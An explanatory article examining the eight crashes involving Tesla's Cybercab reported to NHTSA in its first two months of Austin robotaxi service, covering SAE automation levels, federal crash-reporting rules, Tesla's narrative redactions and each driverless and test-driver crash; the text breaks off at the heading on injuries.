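# The eight crashes reported in the Tesla Cybercab's first two months of service

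## What is the Cybercab, and how did it begin carrying passengers?

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla designed to drive itself. The version that carries the public has no steering wheel or pedals. On 3 September 2026 it joined Tesla's Robotaxi ride-hailing service in Austin, Texas, which until then had used only the company's conventional cars. By November, records from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, showed eight crashes involving Cybercabs. In four of them the car was driving itself with no driver or Tesla employee aboard, and none was moving faster than about 5 mph (8 km/h). The other four involved test cars that had manual controls, with a human driver aboard and driver assistance switched on.

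The cars in both groups share a body and a name. They differ in who was supposed to be driving.

### The car and its two versions

The Cybercab is a small car with butterfly doors, a large touchscreen and trunk space for two checked suitcases and two carry-ons, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). It has no mirrors. The passenger's only control over the driving is a stop button. When a passenger presses it, the car pulls over as soon as it safely can and connects them to Tesla's support staff.

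The Cybercab navigates mainly with cameras. It has no lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar "a fool's errand" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). Cameras are known to work less well on dark streets, where there is little of the light and contrast they need to separate an object from its background.

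Tesla also runs a test version with a steering wheel and pedals, so that a human can take over. In early November 2026, about two dozen Cybercabs with temporary steering wheels and test drivers were on public roads around Detroit, according to *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents. The cars operated out of a Tesla collision repair shop in the suburb of Southfield. Tesla had not announced a date for carrying passengers in the Detroit area.

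### Who has to respond when something goes wrong

Engineers classify automated cars on a scale from 0 to 5, maintained by the standards body SAE International. Levels 2 and 4 are the relevant ones for the Cybercab, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by who has to respond when something goes wrong.

In a Level 2 car, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human behind the wheel must watch the road the whole time and step in without waiting for a warning. If a van ahead stops suddenly and the software fails to brake, the human must brake, even if the software has driven for an hour without a mistake. Tesla sells a version of this driver assistance to private owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

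A Level 4 car has no such human. Its automated driving system does all the driving, and if a part fails or the car meets a situation beyond the software's abilities, the system itself has to bring the car to a safe stop. The passenger may be asleep. This holds only within set conditions, such as a particular part of a city, certain hours or certain kinds of road, and the company chooses those conditions. (A Level 5 car would have no such limits. Level 3 sits in between: the human may look away but must take over when the car asks.)

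The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car could have better software than a Level 4 car. But the level affects what a crash can reveal. When a Level 2 car hits something, both the software and the supervising human have usually missed a chance to prevent it, unless the other party left no time to react. In a Level 4 car, nobody inside is responsible for catching the software's mistakes.

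The passenger Cybercab makes sense only as a Level 4 car, because a rider without a steering wheel or brake cannot supervise the driving. The stop button does not change that, since the software still has to stop the car. The test version looks similar, but it is a Level 2 car when it has a driver and driver assistance is engaged.

A safety monitor is a Tesla employee who rides in a robotaxi and can stop it. A remote operator steers, brakes and accelerates the car from another location, unlike a support agent, who talks to passengers. A mistake made while a remote operator is driving is due more to the operator or the data link than to the automated driving system.

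Remote operators are also the basis of a dispute about whether Tesla has reached Level 4. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's crash reports and argues that they cast doubt on the company's claim. The order of events in each case matters more than the total. The system has met the Level 4 requirement if the car had already stopped safely when a remote operator moved it out of the way, but not if the car needed the operator to reach safety.

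### From the unveiling to the first rides

Tesla showed a Cybercab prototype in October 2024. Its ride-hailing service began in Austin in June 2025, before the Cybercab carried passengers, and used the Model Y, an ordinary five-seat car with a steering wheel and pedals. A safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat.

Tesla began withdrawing the monitors in January 2026, but the change was gradual and varied by city. Its first safety report on the Robotaxi service counts miles driven without monitors from 22 January, according to 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Texas fleet. Seven months later, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running fully autonomously and that progress had been slow. In Dallas, Tesla's Model Ys did not begin running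 at all hours without a monitor in the driver's seat until 11 November. In the San Francisco Bay Area, human drivers were still supervising the cars later that month because of California's rules. A crash of a "Tesla robotaxi" in 2026 may therefore have happened with or without an employee on board, depending on the city and the month.

Tesla started producing the Cybercab in 2026 and put production cars on public roads for engineering tests in the second quarter. *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) reported that by 1 July Tesla was testing the car without a steering wheel in Austin.

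The first public rides followed on Thursday, 3 September. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the service covered limited areas of Austin but was open to anyone (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal safety standards. Tesla had not yet announced when it would start charging for rides, but a rider reported paying $20 for a trip within the first two weeks.

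Customers request a ride in the Robotaxi app but don't choose the model. Tesla's system sends either a Cybercab or a Model Y, depending on which cars are free and how many people are traveling. Both models are part of the same service in Austin, and announcements about opening hours usually cover the whole service.

### Where and when it may drive

Tesla has changed the limits on the service several times since the launch, so a statement about them is only good for its date.

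For its first eleven weeks the Cybercab carried the public only in Austin. It began carrying passengers in Dallas on 19 November, Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio and the Florida cities in the network then had only the Model Y. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Austin and Dallas were still the only cities with Cybercabs on 2 December, and Tesla planned to add Miami on 10 December. Tesla was also expanding the Austin service area to include the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park.

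Tesla has also extended the service's hours. Just before the launch, its robotaxis ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, according to Schock (2026), in *Tesla rüstet Robotaxi-Flotte vor Cybercab-Start auf*, a partly AI-written German news item. Potter gives the same closing time for Austin. On 3 October Musk announced that the Austin service would run until 11 p.m. By 17 October it ran until midnight, according to Rockweew (2026), in *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin*. By 23 October it ran until 1 a.m., and Tesla had added the Circuit of the Americas, the racetrack outside the city, in time for the Formula 1 Grand Prix, according to Rockweew (2026), in *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1*.

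Musk explained the caution at night in October, writing that the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets that are hard to see, down to "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Such low contrast is a problem for a car that relies only on cameras. As a result of this caution, the early Cybercab fleet drove mostly in daylight and in the evening, and little or not at all in the small hours.

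The cars also stayed off highways, at least as of 14 September. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, describes a rider's trip from a supermarket in north Austin to the Domain, a nearby shopping district. The trip takes about ten minutes by highway, but the Cybercab took 70, heading far south through East Austin on surface streets. Riders who discussed the trip online thought the car had to follow a commuter rail line until it reached a bridge, because in their experience the robotaxis avoid level railroad crossings as well as highways. The highway limit is well established for that date, but the railroad explanation rests on riders' observations, and Tesla has not confirmed it.

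These restrictions are the "set conditions" of Level 4 in practice, and they affect the kinds of crashes the service can have. A car that stays on city streets constantly encounters parked cars, driveways and pedestrians, but it never drives at highway speed, so it can't crash at that speed.

### How many Cybercabs carry passengers

Tesla has not published a running count of the Cybercabs that carry passengers, and the available figures measure different things. Texas has a register of driverless vehicles, to which Tesla adds its own cars. Tesla has made one claim about the number in service, which appears in EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026). Riders also log the individual cars they come across, and *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) compares that log with the register.

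| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 45 | On the Texas register | Xinhua |
| By 11 October | More than 300 | In service in Austin, according to Tesla | EcoPortal |
| Late October to 17 November | 573 | On the Texas register | 凤凰网 |
| 17 November | 773 | On the Texas register, after Tesla added 200 in a day | 凤凰网 |
| 26 November | 1,107 | On the Texas register, after Tesla added 285 in a day | Hale |
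| By 29 November | 518 | Registered cars that riders had logged | Hale |

The register is best treated as an upper limit on the number of working Cybercabs in Texas. Registration permits a car to operate but doesn't show which city it is in or whether it has carried anyone. In mid-November, for instance, a video showed more than 50 Cybercabs parked in a Dallas lot days before service opened there. The riders' log undercounts because it omits any car that no contributor has seen, though it may also include cars spotted in October that have since left service. Together, the figures suggest dozens of working Cybercabs at the start of September, about 300 in the first half of October if Tesla's claim is right, and probably more than 500 by the end of November.

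At the launch, ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) gave a much larger number, reporting that "Tesla is deploying about 1,000 fully autonomous Cybercabs in Austin". The figure comes from the form with which the regulator opened its inquiry, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which lists the population, meaning the number of vehicles under investigation, as "1,000 (Estimated)". The same form describes the launch as a deployment of "a small number" of Cybercabs, which Tesla planned to expand gradually.

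Other evidence from that week supports the smaller number. The evening before the launch, Tesla had 420 driverless vehicles on the Texas register, and only 45 were Cybercabs. The Associated Press, in Condon (2026), *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, put the number on the streets in the dozens. NHTSA's estimate of 1,000 looks like a round placeholder. Five weeks later, the agency used the same figure for Model Y robotaxis and Cybercabs together in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the form for a separate petition.

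The Texas register passed 1,000 Cybercabs in late November, but during the car's first two months of service the fleet grew from a few dozen cars to several hundred. Dividing the crashes from that period by 1,000 cars therefore understates the number of crashes per car.

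## What must a company report after a crash, and what does the public see?

The count of eight crashes comes from reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance since 2021. It is the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind in the United States, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) noted in a comment to the agency. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, from May 2026, NHTSA requested three more years of federal approval to collect the reports.

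### Who has to report, and when the clock starts

The order applies to carmakers, driving-system suppliers and automated-car operators that NHTSA lists by name. Private owners and independent dealers have no duties under it. Tesla builds and operates the Cybercab, so it writes the reports on its own cars' crashes. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

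The order covers a crash if it happened on a publicly accessible US road and the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash therefore still counts if the driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact. An attempt to switch the system on counts too, even if the car rejected it. The order also treats a car as involved in some crashes where it touched nothing, such as when someone alleges that its sudden braking made two other cars collide.

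The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash, which can be later than the day it happened. Notice means information from any source, including the car's own data, a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the information or disagrees with it.

A carmaker may never hear about a crash in a privately owned car with driver assistance, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the order and its data. This problem matters less for the Cybercab than for the cars Tesla sells, because Tesla runs both the passenger Cybercabs and the test cars and should learn of nearly every crash in either group. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit testing and advocacy organization, welcomed NHTSA's decision to keep the order in 2025 but objected that the new version dropped some earlier reporting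 requirements and did little about underreporting.

### Why four and four are not the same kind of four

The order requires companies to report a much wider range of crashes for automated driving systems than for driver assistance. NHTSA says this is because automated driving systems are more highly automated and include cars with no driver at all.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
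|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle involved | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow truck removes any vehicle involved | Report within five days | No report on this ground |
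| Property damage is likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage is $1,000 or less, but the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage is $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the car | No report | No report |

If a Cybercab driving itself with nobody at the controls clips a post at 3 mph and does $300 of damage, Tesla has to report the crash. Tesla doesn't have to report the same crash if it involves a test car with a driver and driver assistance engaged. That holds even if the damage runs to thousands of dollars and the car is towed, as long as no airbag deploys, nobody goes to a hospital and no vulnerable road user is struck. According to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), a Reddit user posted photographs in October 2026 of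 a Cybercab with the panel torn off its front door. That damage alone would not require a report if driver assistance was engaged.

So the four driverless crashes should be close to a full list of the reportable driverless crashes, including minor ones, in a certain period. The four test-driver crashes are only the serious ones, and nobody outside Tesla can say how many minor collisions the test fleet had. Each of those four probably had a serious feature, even where the published account sounds mild. Loynds reports that nobody went to a hospital after a test car hit an SUV at 11 mph in Lehi, Utah. That crash must have met one of the other criteria, perhaps an airbag deploying in either vehicle, unless Tesla filed a report it didn't have to.

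Other companies' records show this effect. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, a website that matches the federal reports to vehicle models in known robotaxi fleets, listed 50 recent crashes at the start of September 2026. Four involved Tesla's driver assistance, at speeds of 43 to 73 mph, and the other 46 involved automated driving systems, at 0 to 33 mph. Part of this gap exists because people often use driver assistance on highways. But the narrower criteria also exclude most driver-assistance crashes at parking-lot speeds. The order therefore explains part of the similar gap between the two groups of Cybercab crashes.

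The company initially decides which set of rules applies, and the choice is debatable for a test Cybercab. Under the order, a prototype of a system meant to become an automated driving system already counts as one, whether or not a safety driver is on board. Tesla designed the Cybercab to drive itself, so its test cars arguably run such a prototype. But a car whose driver must supervise all the time fits the order's definition of Level 2, and Tesla reported the four crashes that way. Under the other category, Tesla would also have had to report every minor crash that met the lower thresholds. NHTSA acknowledges that companies confused the two categories in both directions under earlier versions of the order, and it is working with them to correct the entries.

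### What a report contains

Companies fill in an online form, mostly with short coded answers, and NHTSA publishes the results as spreadsheets. It puts reports on automated driving and driver assistance in separate files, so anyone who downloads only one will find half of the Cybercab crashes. A third file holds reports that don't specify the system.

One early crash report on the Robotaxi service shows how little the coded answers can convey. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* reproduces the main fields: a 2026 Model Y, September 2025, 01:25, automated driving system engaged, a parking lot, partly cloudy weather, property damage with no reported injuries, and a collision with "Other Fixed Object". Tesla had withheld the narrative, the free-text account of the crash, so readers couldn't tell what the object was. *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed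 by latest NHTSA report* (McDee, 2026) later described what is probably the same crash, in which a robotaxi hit a metal chain at 6 mph in Austin that month. Cameras have trouble picking out a thin chain, so the missing detail is directly relevant to what went wrong.

Several of the coded fields are easy to misread, including speed, which is recorded only for the reporting company's own car before the crash. In Platform Aeronaut's list, 16 of the 35 crashes involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have a speed of 0 mph, which usually means that someone ran into a stationary car. A low speed is good evidence that the automated car didn't hit anything with much force, but weaker evidence that the collision was gentle, because a truck could hit a stopped robotaxi at 40 mph and the speed field would still read zero.

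The injury field is titled "Highest Injury Severity Alleged". NHTSA added "Alleged" in an earlier revision, according to its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, and the word fits a system in which companies pass on claims they haven't checked. Companies can also enter "unknown". NHTSA gives the example of a company that learns from a car's data link that an airbag has deployed but doesn't yet know whether anyone was hurt. The company still has to file within five days. One Cybercab report, for a test car that hit another car at 53 mph, lists the injury severity as "unknown". This means that Tesla had not reported an answer, so the crash should not be counted as injury-free.

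If a company receives materially new information about a crash that it had to report within five days, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month, but it does not have to seek out such information. Fortune (2026) described one such update, in which Tesla added a hospitalization to its report on a robotaxi crash from July 2025. Companies have no regular duty to update their monthly reports of minor driverless crashes.

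The spreadsheet can have more rows than there were crashes. Each new version of a report gets its own row with the same report number, and two companies may report the same crash if they hold different information. NHTSA adds an incident number so that readers can group these rows, but it warns that incident numbers can be wrong when a company omits or mistypes the car's identification number.

Another field records the type of operator in charge. According to McDee, Tesla first used the code for a remote operator in a report that NHTSA released in July 2026, about a Model Y that hit a tree stump in Houston. By then Tesla had filed reports on 22 crashes involving its automated driving system. At least two earlier crashes had also happened under a remote operator's control, but outsiders learned this only from the narratives. Anyone who relied on the coded fields would have attributed those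 crashes to the software.

None of these fields establishes who was at fault. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, which includes another driver hitting a Cybercab that is waiting at a light. The narrative often makes clear who hit whom, but it is the company's own account, and NHTSA publishes it without checking it.

### What Tesla has kept from public view

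A company may ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. The rest of the report is public, except for personal details such as the last six digits of the car's identification number.

To withhold part of a narrative, the company ticks a box, puts brackets around the words and sends NHTSA's chief counsel a separate request with its reasons. A standard notice replaces those words in the public version, and NHTSA keeps them confidential until the chief counsel rules. NHTSA urges companies in its instructions to limit each request to information that qualifies for protection, which is hard to reconcile with withholding a whole narrative.

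Fortune reported that in February 2026 Tesla was still redacting the whole narrative from every Robotaxi crash report, unlike Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The previous autumn, Electrek had said only that Waymo redacted less than Tesla. Waymo's reports showed that other drivers had caused many of its crashes, often by hitting the robotaxi from behind. The same might have been true of Tesla's crashes, but nobody outside the company could check.

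In May 2026 Tesla released the narratives of its robotaxi crashes, including the older ones. They helped the company because, by McDee's reading, most of the crashes were low-speed collisions that other drivers had caused. They also revealed the two earlier crashes under remote control, in July 2025 and January 2026.

The change did not extend to driver assistance. According to AutoPro's Vietnamese news report *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), Tesla withheld the narratives of all four test-driver crashes as confidential business information. The practice extends beyond the Cybercab. Two days after the November data came out, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) raised the same problem with redacted records of deaths in Teslas using driver assistance.

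Tesla may have a better case for secrecy about a test program than about a public taxi service, since a crash narrative could reveal what its engineers were trying out. That reason seems weaker for withholding who hit whom, which a police report would normally record. The public has the least information about the more serious group of Cybercab crashes. It has Tesla's account of the driverless crashes, but only the coded fields and press reports based on them for the others.

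### Which weeks the November data covers

NHTSA published the data with the eight crashes on 16 November 2026, 74 days after the Cybercab's first public rides. Electrek's report that day put the total at eight "barely two months" after the launch, which describes when the records became public. AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026) reproduces the opening of that report. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news story, placed the crashes themselves in the two months after the launch, but the filings almost certainly cover a shorter period.

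NHTSA releases the data monthly, about a month behind. Its release of 15 June 2023 included reports received through 14 May. The files on its website in June 2026 ran to 15 May, and the July release covered mid-May to mid-June. At the start of September, the newest crashes on Platform Aeronaut's list were from July. The list had only 17 crashes from July, compared with at least 33 from June, which is consistent with the data ending partway through July. In mid-September, *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported July's driver-assistance crashes as news.

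If the pattern held, the November release contained reports that NHTSA had received by about 15 October, six weeks after the launch. The period is shorter for minor driverless crashes, which are reported monthly. Tesla had until 15 October to report those it learned of in September. The deadline for those it learned of in October was Monday 16 November, the day the data came out, because the 15th was a Sunday. The data may include some October crashes that Tesla reported early, but only September, the first four weeks of service, should be complete. Serious crashes, which must be reported within five days, should be complete to about 10 October.

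NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each crash, so the exact dates are unavailable. AutoPro dates all four test-driver crashes to September, which agrees with the estimate.

The shorter period matters for any crash rate. Companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so anyone calculating a rate has to find the mileage elsewhere and match it to the weeks the crash records cover. Dividing the four driverless crashes by all the miles driven up to mid-November would make the rate too low, because it would include weeks when the passenger fleet had grown to its largest and most of the crash records were still missing. Minor driverless crashes from October should first appear in the release due in mid-December.

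## What happened in the four driverless crashes?

In two of the four driverless crashes, another vehicle ran into the Cybercab. In the other two, the Cybercab hit a pothole and drove off a curb, apparently with no other vehicle involved. All four happened in Austin.

Tesla's narratives of these crashes are public, but the press has reduced each to a phrase. Loynds gives the fullest list, based on Electrek's reading of the federal data. The table combines that list with the 5 mph ceiling that Electrek reported for the group and with the damage threshold that applies to each crash under NHTSA's reporting order.

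| Crash | Cybercab's speed | What made the contact | Damage that requires a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pothole | 5 mph | The Cybercab drove into a pothole | Any |
| Parking lot | 5 mph or less | Another car hit the Cybercab | More than $1,000 |
| Traffic | 5 mph or less | A vehicle hit the Cybercab from behind | More than $1,000 |
| Sidewalk | 3 mph | The Cybercab crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb | Any |

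Loynds doesn't explicitly label these as the four driverless Cybercab crashes, and the list follows a passage about Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet, which includes Model Ys. But the list matches those crashes well, because it has exactly four items, both speeds given are within the ceiling, and Loynds describes the test-driver crashes separately. AutoPro reports that the driverless crashes happened in parking lots or at narrow junctions, which fits the parking-lot collision and could fit the others.

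The exact dates of the four Cybercab crashes are not public, but they very probably happened between 3 and 30 September. According to AutoSpies, the crashes happened in Robotaxi service, which the car joined on 3 September. Motorhead counts 24 crashes of Tesla robotaxis without safety monitors: three a month from May to July, nine in August, six in September and none later. The Cybercab was therefore very probably involved in four of the six September crashes.

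It is less clear who was in the cars. Loynds mentions that the Cybercab hit from behind had no driver aboard, but no passenger Cybercab has a driver, and the car may still have been carrying a rider. Tesla usually states in its narratives whether a car had a rider. The published descriptions fit an empty car on its way to a pickup as well as they fit a car with two people in it.

### The two collisions in which another vehicle hit the Cybercab

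The rear-end collision is the easier of the two to interpret. Drivers are supposed to leave enough room to stop, so the one behind is usually at fault. The main exception is when the car in front brakes hard for no good reason, a known complaint about automated cars. The Cybercab's low speed doesn't rule that out, because hard braking would also have left it moving slowly.

One sentence from a full narrative can settle the question. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14630* reproduces a narrative of a March 2026 crash in Austin, in which a Model Y robotaxi was stopped at a stop sign when a truck behind it moved forward and hit it. The robotaxi had done nothing unexpected, so that account leaves little room to blame its software. The one-line description of the Cybercab crash omits whether the car was waiting, crawling or braking.

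The parking-lot collision is harder to judge. Loynds describes the Cybercab as being hit by another car, so the other car probably moved into it. But this description comes only from Tesla's side, and it doesn't establish that the Cybercab was blameless. Drivers reversing out of parking spaces have a poor view, and a robotaxi can contribute to a collision by stopping behind one of them or by creeping forward when a human would have waited.

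The recorded speed in both cases is the Cybercab's own, not that of the vehicle that hit it. Tesla recorded 0 mph for the Model Y at the stop sign and for another Model Y that was waiting at a red light when it and a city bus collided (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 13781-13648*).

Electrek found that none of the four Cybercabs was moving faster than 5 mph, but this doesn't show that all four impacts were gentle. Suppose a Cybercab is moving at 3 mph when a car of the same weight hits it from behind at 20 mph. If the cars don't bounce apart, they move off together at 11.5 mph, so the Cybercab and anyone inside it gain 8.5 mph almost instantly. The report would still record the Cybercab's speed as 3 mph.

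Judging by the reporting rules, these two collisions were probably more than light taps. Tesla presumably expected the damage in each to exceed the $1,000 threshold, unless something else, such as a tow, triggered the reports. That threshold is low for a new car, since replacing a damaged bumper can cost as much.

### The pothole

Because a pothole doesn't move, the Cybercab's own path caused the contact, but that alone doesn't show that it drove badly. At 5 mph a car covers about seven feet a second and can brake to a stop in less than two feet on dry pavement, so the system had time to stop if it recognized the hole at even a short distance. Either it failed to recognize the hole, or it recognized it and drove through anyway.

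Driving through a pothole isn't always a mistake. A careful human who can't steer around one because of oncoming traffic will slow down and roll over it, perhaps at about 5 mph. The description doesn't cover how big the hole was, whether water hid it, or whether the car had room to go around. Most human drivers who hit a pothole at that speed would never report it.

A different Tesla robotaxi, a Model Y in Dallas, hit a pothole in the same month, and the two crashes are easy to confuse. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* says the Model Y was traveling at about 29 mph near a work zone with two riders aboard. One rider later alleged that they had sought medical care, and the report lists the crash as a minor injury with hospitalization.

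### The drive across the sidewalk

The sidewalk crash is the clearest driving error of the four. Loynds describes the Cybercab as going across the sidewalk and then down the curb at 3 mph, roughly walking pace. That order means the car was heading into the street, most likely from a parking lot or other private property. It probably didn't swerve off the road toward pedestrians, although it could have mounted the sidewalk earlier and then come back down.

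Cars routinely cross sidewalks at driveways, where the curb slopes down to the road. If the Cybercab was leaving a parking lot, its mistake was to cross where there was no slope. The system may have failed to detect the drop, detected it but treated it as drivable, or followed a planned route that put the exit in the wrong place. The published description doesn't have enough detail to tell which of these happened.

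The damage may have been trivial, since dropping off a curb at 3 mph mostly endangers the car's wheels and underside. The error is more worrying, because people on a sidewalk don't expect a car to cross it away from a driveway, and avoiding them would have depended on the same system that had just chosen the wrong place to cross.

All of this assumes that the software was driving. Tesla's remote operators can also steer its robotaxis, and an operator might drive slowly over a curb to free a stuck car. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so a passenger or police officer can't drive it normally.

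The coded fields aren't enough to determine who was in control. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*, a safety monitor in a Model Y asked for help with navigation in January 2026, and a remote operator took over while the car was stopped and drove it forward. Tesla still reported the automated driving system as "verified engaged". Motorhead found the same entry in all five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, and two of those reports didn't mark a remote operator in the relevant field.

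The narratives are more informative, and they suggest that the software was driving. All five mention the remote operator, and four also say that the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue on its own. If an operator had driven the Cybercab over the curb, Tesla would probably have said so, and a journalist summarizing the narrative would have had good reason to include it. Loynds discusses crashes caused by remote operators in the same article but doesn't connect them with the sidewalk. The minor collisions mentioned there involved poles, dumpsters and an SUV.

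Three of the five crashes under remote control happened after Tesla began withdrawing its safety monitors in January 2026. One of those three involved a Model Y that hit a tree stump in Houston, so at most two could have involved a Cybercab. The software was therefore probably driving when the car crossed the sidewalk, though this evidence is indirect. If an operator was in control, the remaining question about the software would be why the car needed help.

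### Injuries, and Tesla's account

AutoPro reports no injuries in the four driverless crashes, and Webtekno places both Cybercab crashes with reported injuries in the test-driver group. Loynds mentions a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital. Readers could confuse it with the pothole crash, which also happened in Austin at 5 mph, but Loynds introduces the injury as belonging to "other crashes", and one of the four test-driver crashes was also in Austin.

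Motorhead's count supports this reading because it includes only one injury crash among Tesla's driverless robotaxis in August and September, and that crash involved a hospitalization. The crash in which a Model Y hit the pothole in Dallas fits that description, which leaves no hospitalizations from Cybercab crashes. Someone could still report an injury later from one of the two collisions with other vehicles, as happened after a robotaxi crash in July 2025.

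Tesla's narratives are its only known account of the four crashes. The articles by Loynds and AutoPro quote no comment from the company. Before the Cybercab launch, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the Robotaxi program had an "impeccable safety record" with "zero notable incidents", according to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*. Soon afterward, a passenger in Austin filmed a robotaxi turning into the plastic posts around a curb extension and continuing the trip.

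None of the four Cybercab crashes would be notable if judged by injuries. But driving across a sidewalk and off the curb is a basic mistake about where the road is, even at walking pace and with no one hurt.

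## What happened in the four crashes with a test driver, and who was hurt?

The other four Cybercabs had a steering wheel, pedals and a test driver who was supposed to be watching the road. They crashed in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah, and Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged each time. One car was traveling at 53 mph. The only crash known to have sent someone to a hospital involved another of the cars, which was moving at 5 mph.

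Loynds describes all four crashes based on Tesla's filings, and the table follows that account. The type of road in Philadelphia comes from Electrek's report, whose opening AutoSpies reproduced.

| Place | Cybercab's speed | Crashed with | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, Texas | 5 mph | Not given | Minor, with a hospital visit |
| Lehi, Utah | 11 mph | SUV | Nobody hospitalized |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania | 53 mph, on a highway | Passenger car | "Unknown" |
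| Tampa, Florida | Not given | Not given | Property damage |

Electrek and AutoPro both placed the 53 mph collision in Philadelphia. Loynds mentions it in the same sentence as the damage in Florida, so a quick reader could think it happened in Tampa.

The report on the Tampa crash has the least detail. Tesla doesn't have to report a crash under driver assistance that only damaged property, so if nobody was hurt, it most likely reported this one because an airbag deployed.

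An airbag is also the most likely reason in Lehi, although 11 mph is a low speed for an airbag to deploy. Carmakers generally design front airbags to deploy in crashes at least as severe as hitting a solid wall at about 10 mph. If a Cybercab hits a stopped SUV 1.5 times its weight at 11 mph and doesn't bounce off, it loses only about 6.6 mph. If a front airbag did deploy, the SUV was probably moving too, and it may have run into the Cybercab.

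Loynds describes the Lehi crash as "hitting an SUV", and Electrek wrote that the Philadelphia Cybercab "hit a car". Both phrases may only restate the coded field for what the Cybercab crashed with, which doesn't establish which vehicle ran into the other. Neither account mentions which parts of the vehicles touched.

### What the missing narratives would add

Tesla withheld the narratives of all four crashes, and a Waymo crash in Philadelphia in April 2026 shows how much a narrative can change a reader's understanding of a crash. The coded entries for the Waymo crash, in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14702*, are close to those for Lehi. They list a speed of 5 mph, an SUV, and a minor injury without hospitalization. According to Waymo's narrative, its car had been waiting at a red light and was starting to move on green when the SUV passed it on the left and the two collided. From the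 coded entries alone, a reader could easily imagine that the robotaxi had rolled into the back of the SUV.

When a Tesla using driver assistance crashes, the public usually gets only the coded entries. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-10653*, from April 2025, a Model Y was going straight at 69 mph on a Las Vegas highway in clear weather when it and a passenger car collided. Tesla redacted the rest. The Model Y could have hit slow traffic, or another driver could have changed lanes into its side. The published description of the Philadelphia Cybercab crash leaves the same possibilities open, and they have very different implications for the software.

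Electrek published a count of 3,953 Tesla reports, and all but two had the redaction notice in place of a narrative, so the redactions in these four cases are not by themselves a sign that Tesla had something unusual to hide. One of the two exceptions was blank. In the other, about a 2023 crash in Onamia, Minnesota, Tesla said it had filed the report by mistake and that its driver assistance had not been involved.

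The count came with the conclusion that Tesla publishes the narratives that make it look good and redacts the rest. That may explain why the company released its robotaxi narratives but not these. It explains individual redactions less well, because other drivers must have plainly caused some of those thousands of crashes, and Tesla redacted those narratives too. The count also makes it less likely that Tesla is protecting the Cybercab test program in particular, since it also redacts the narratives of its customers' crashes.

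### How many people were hurt

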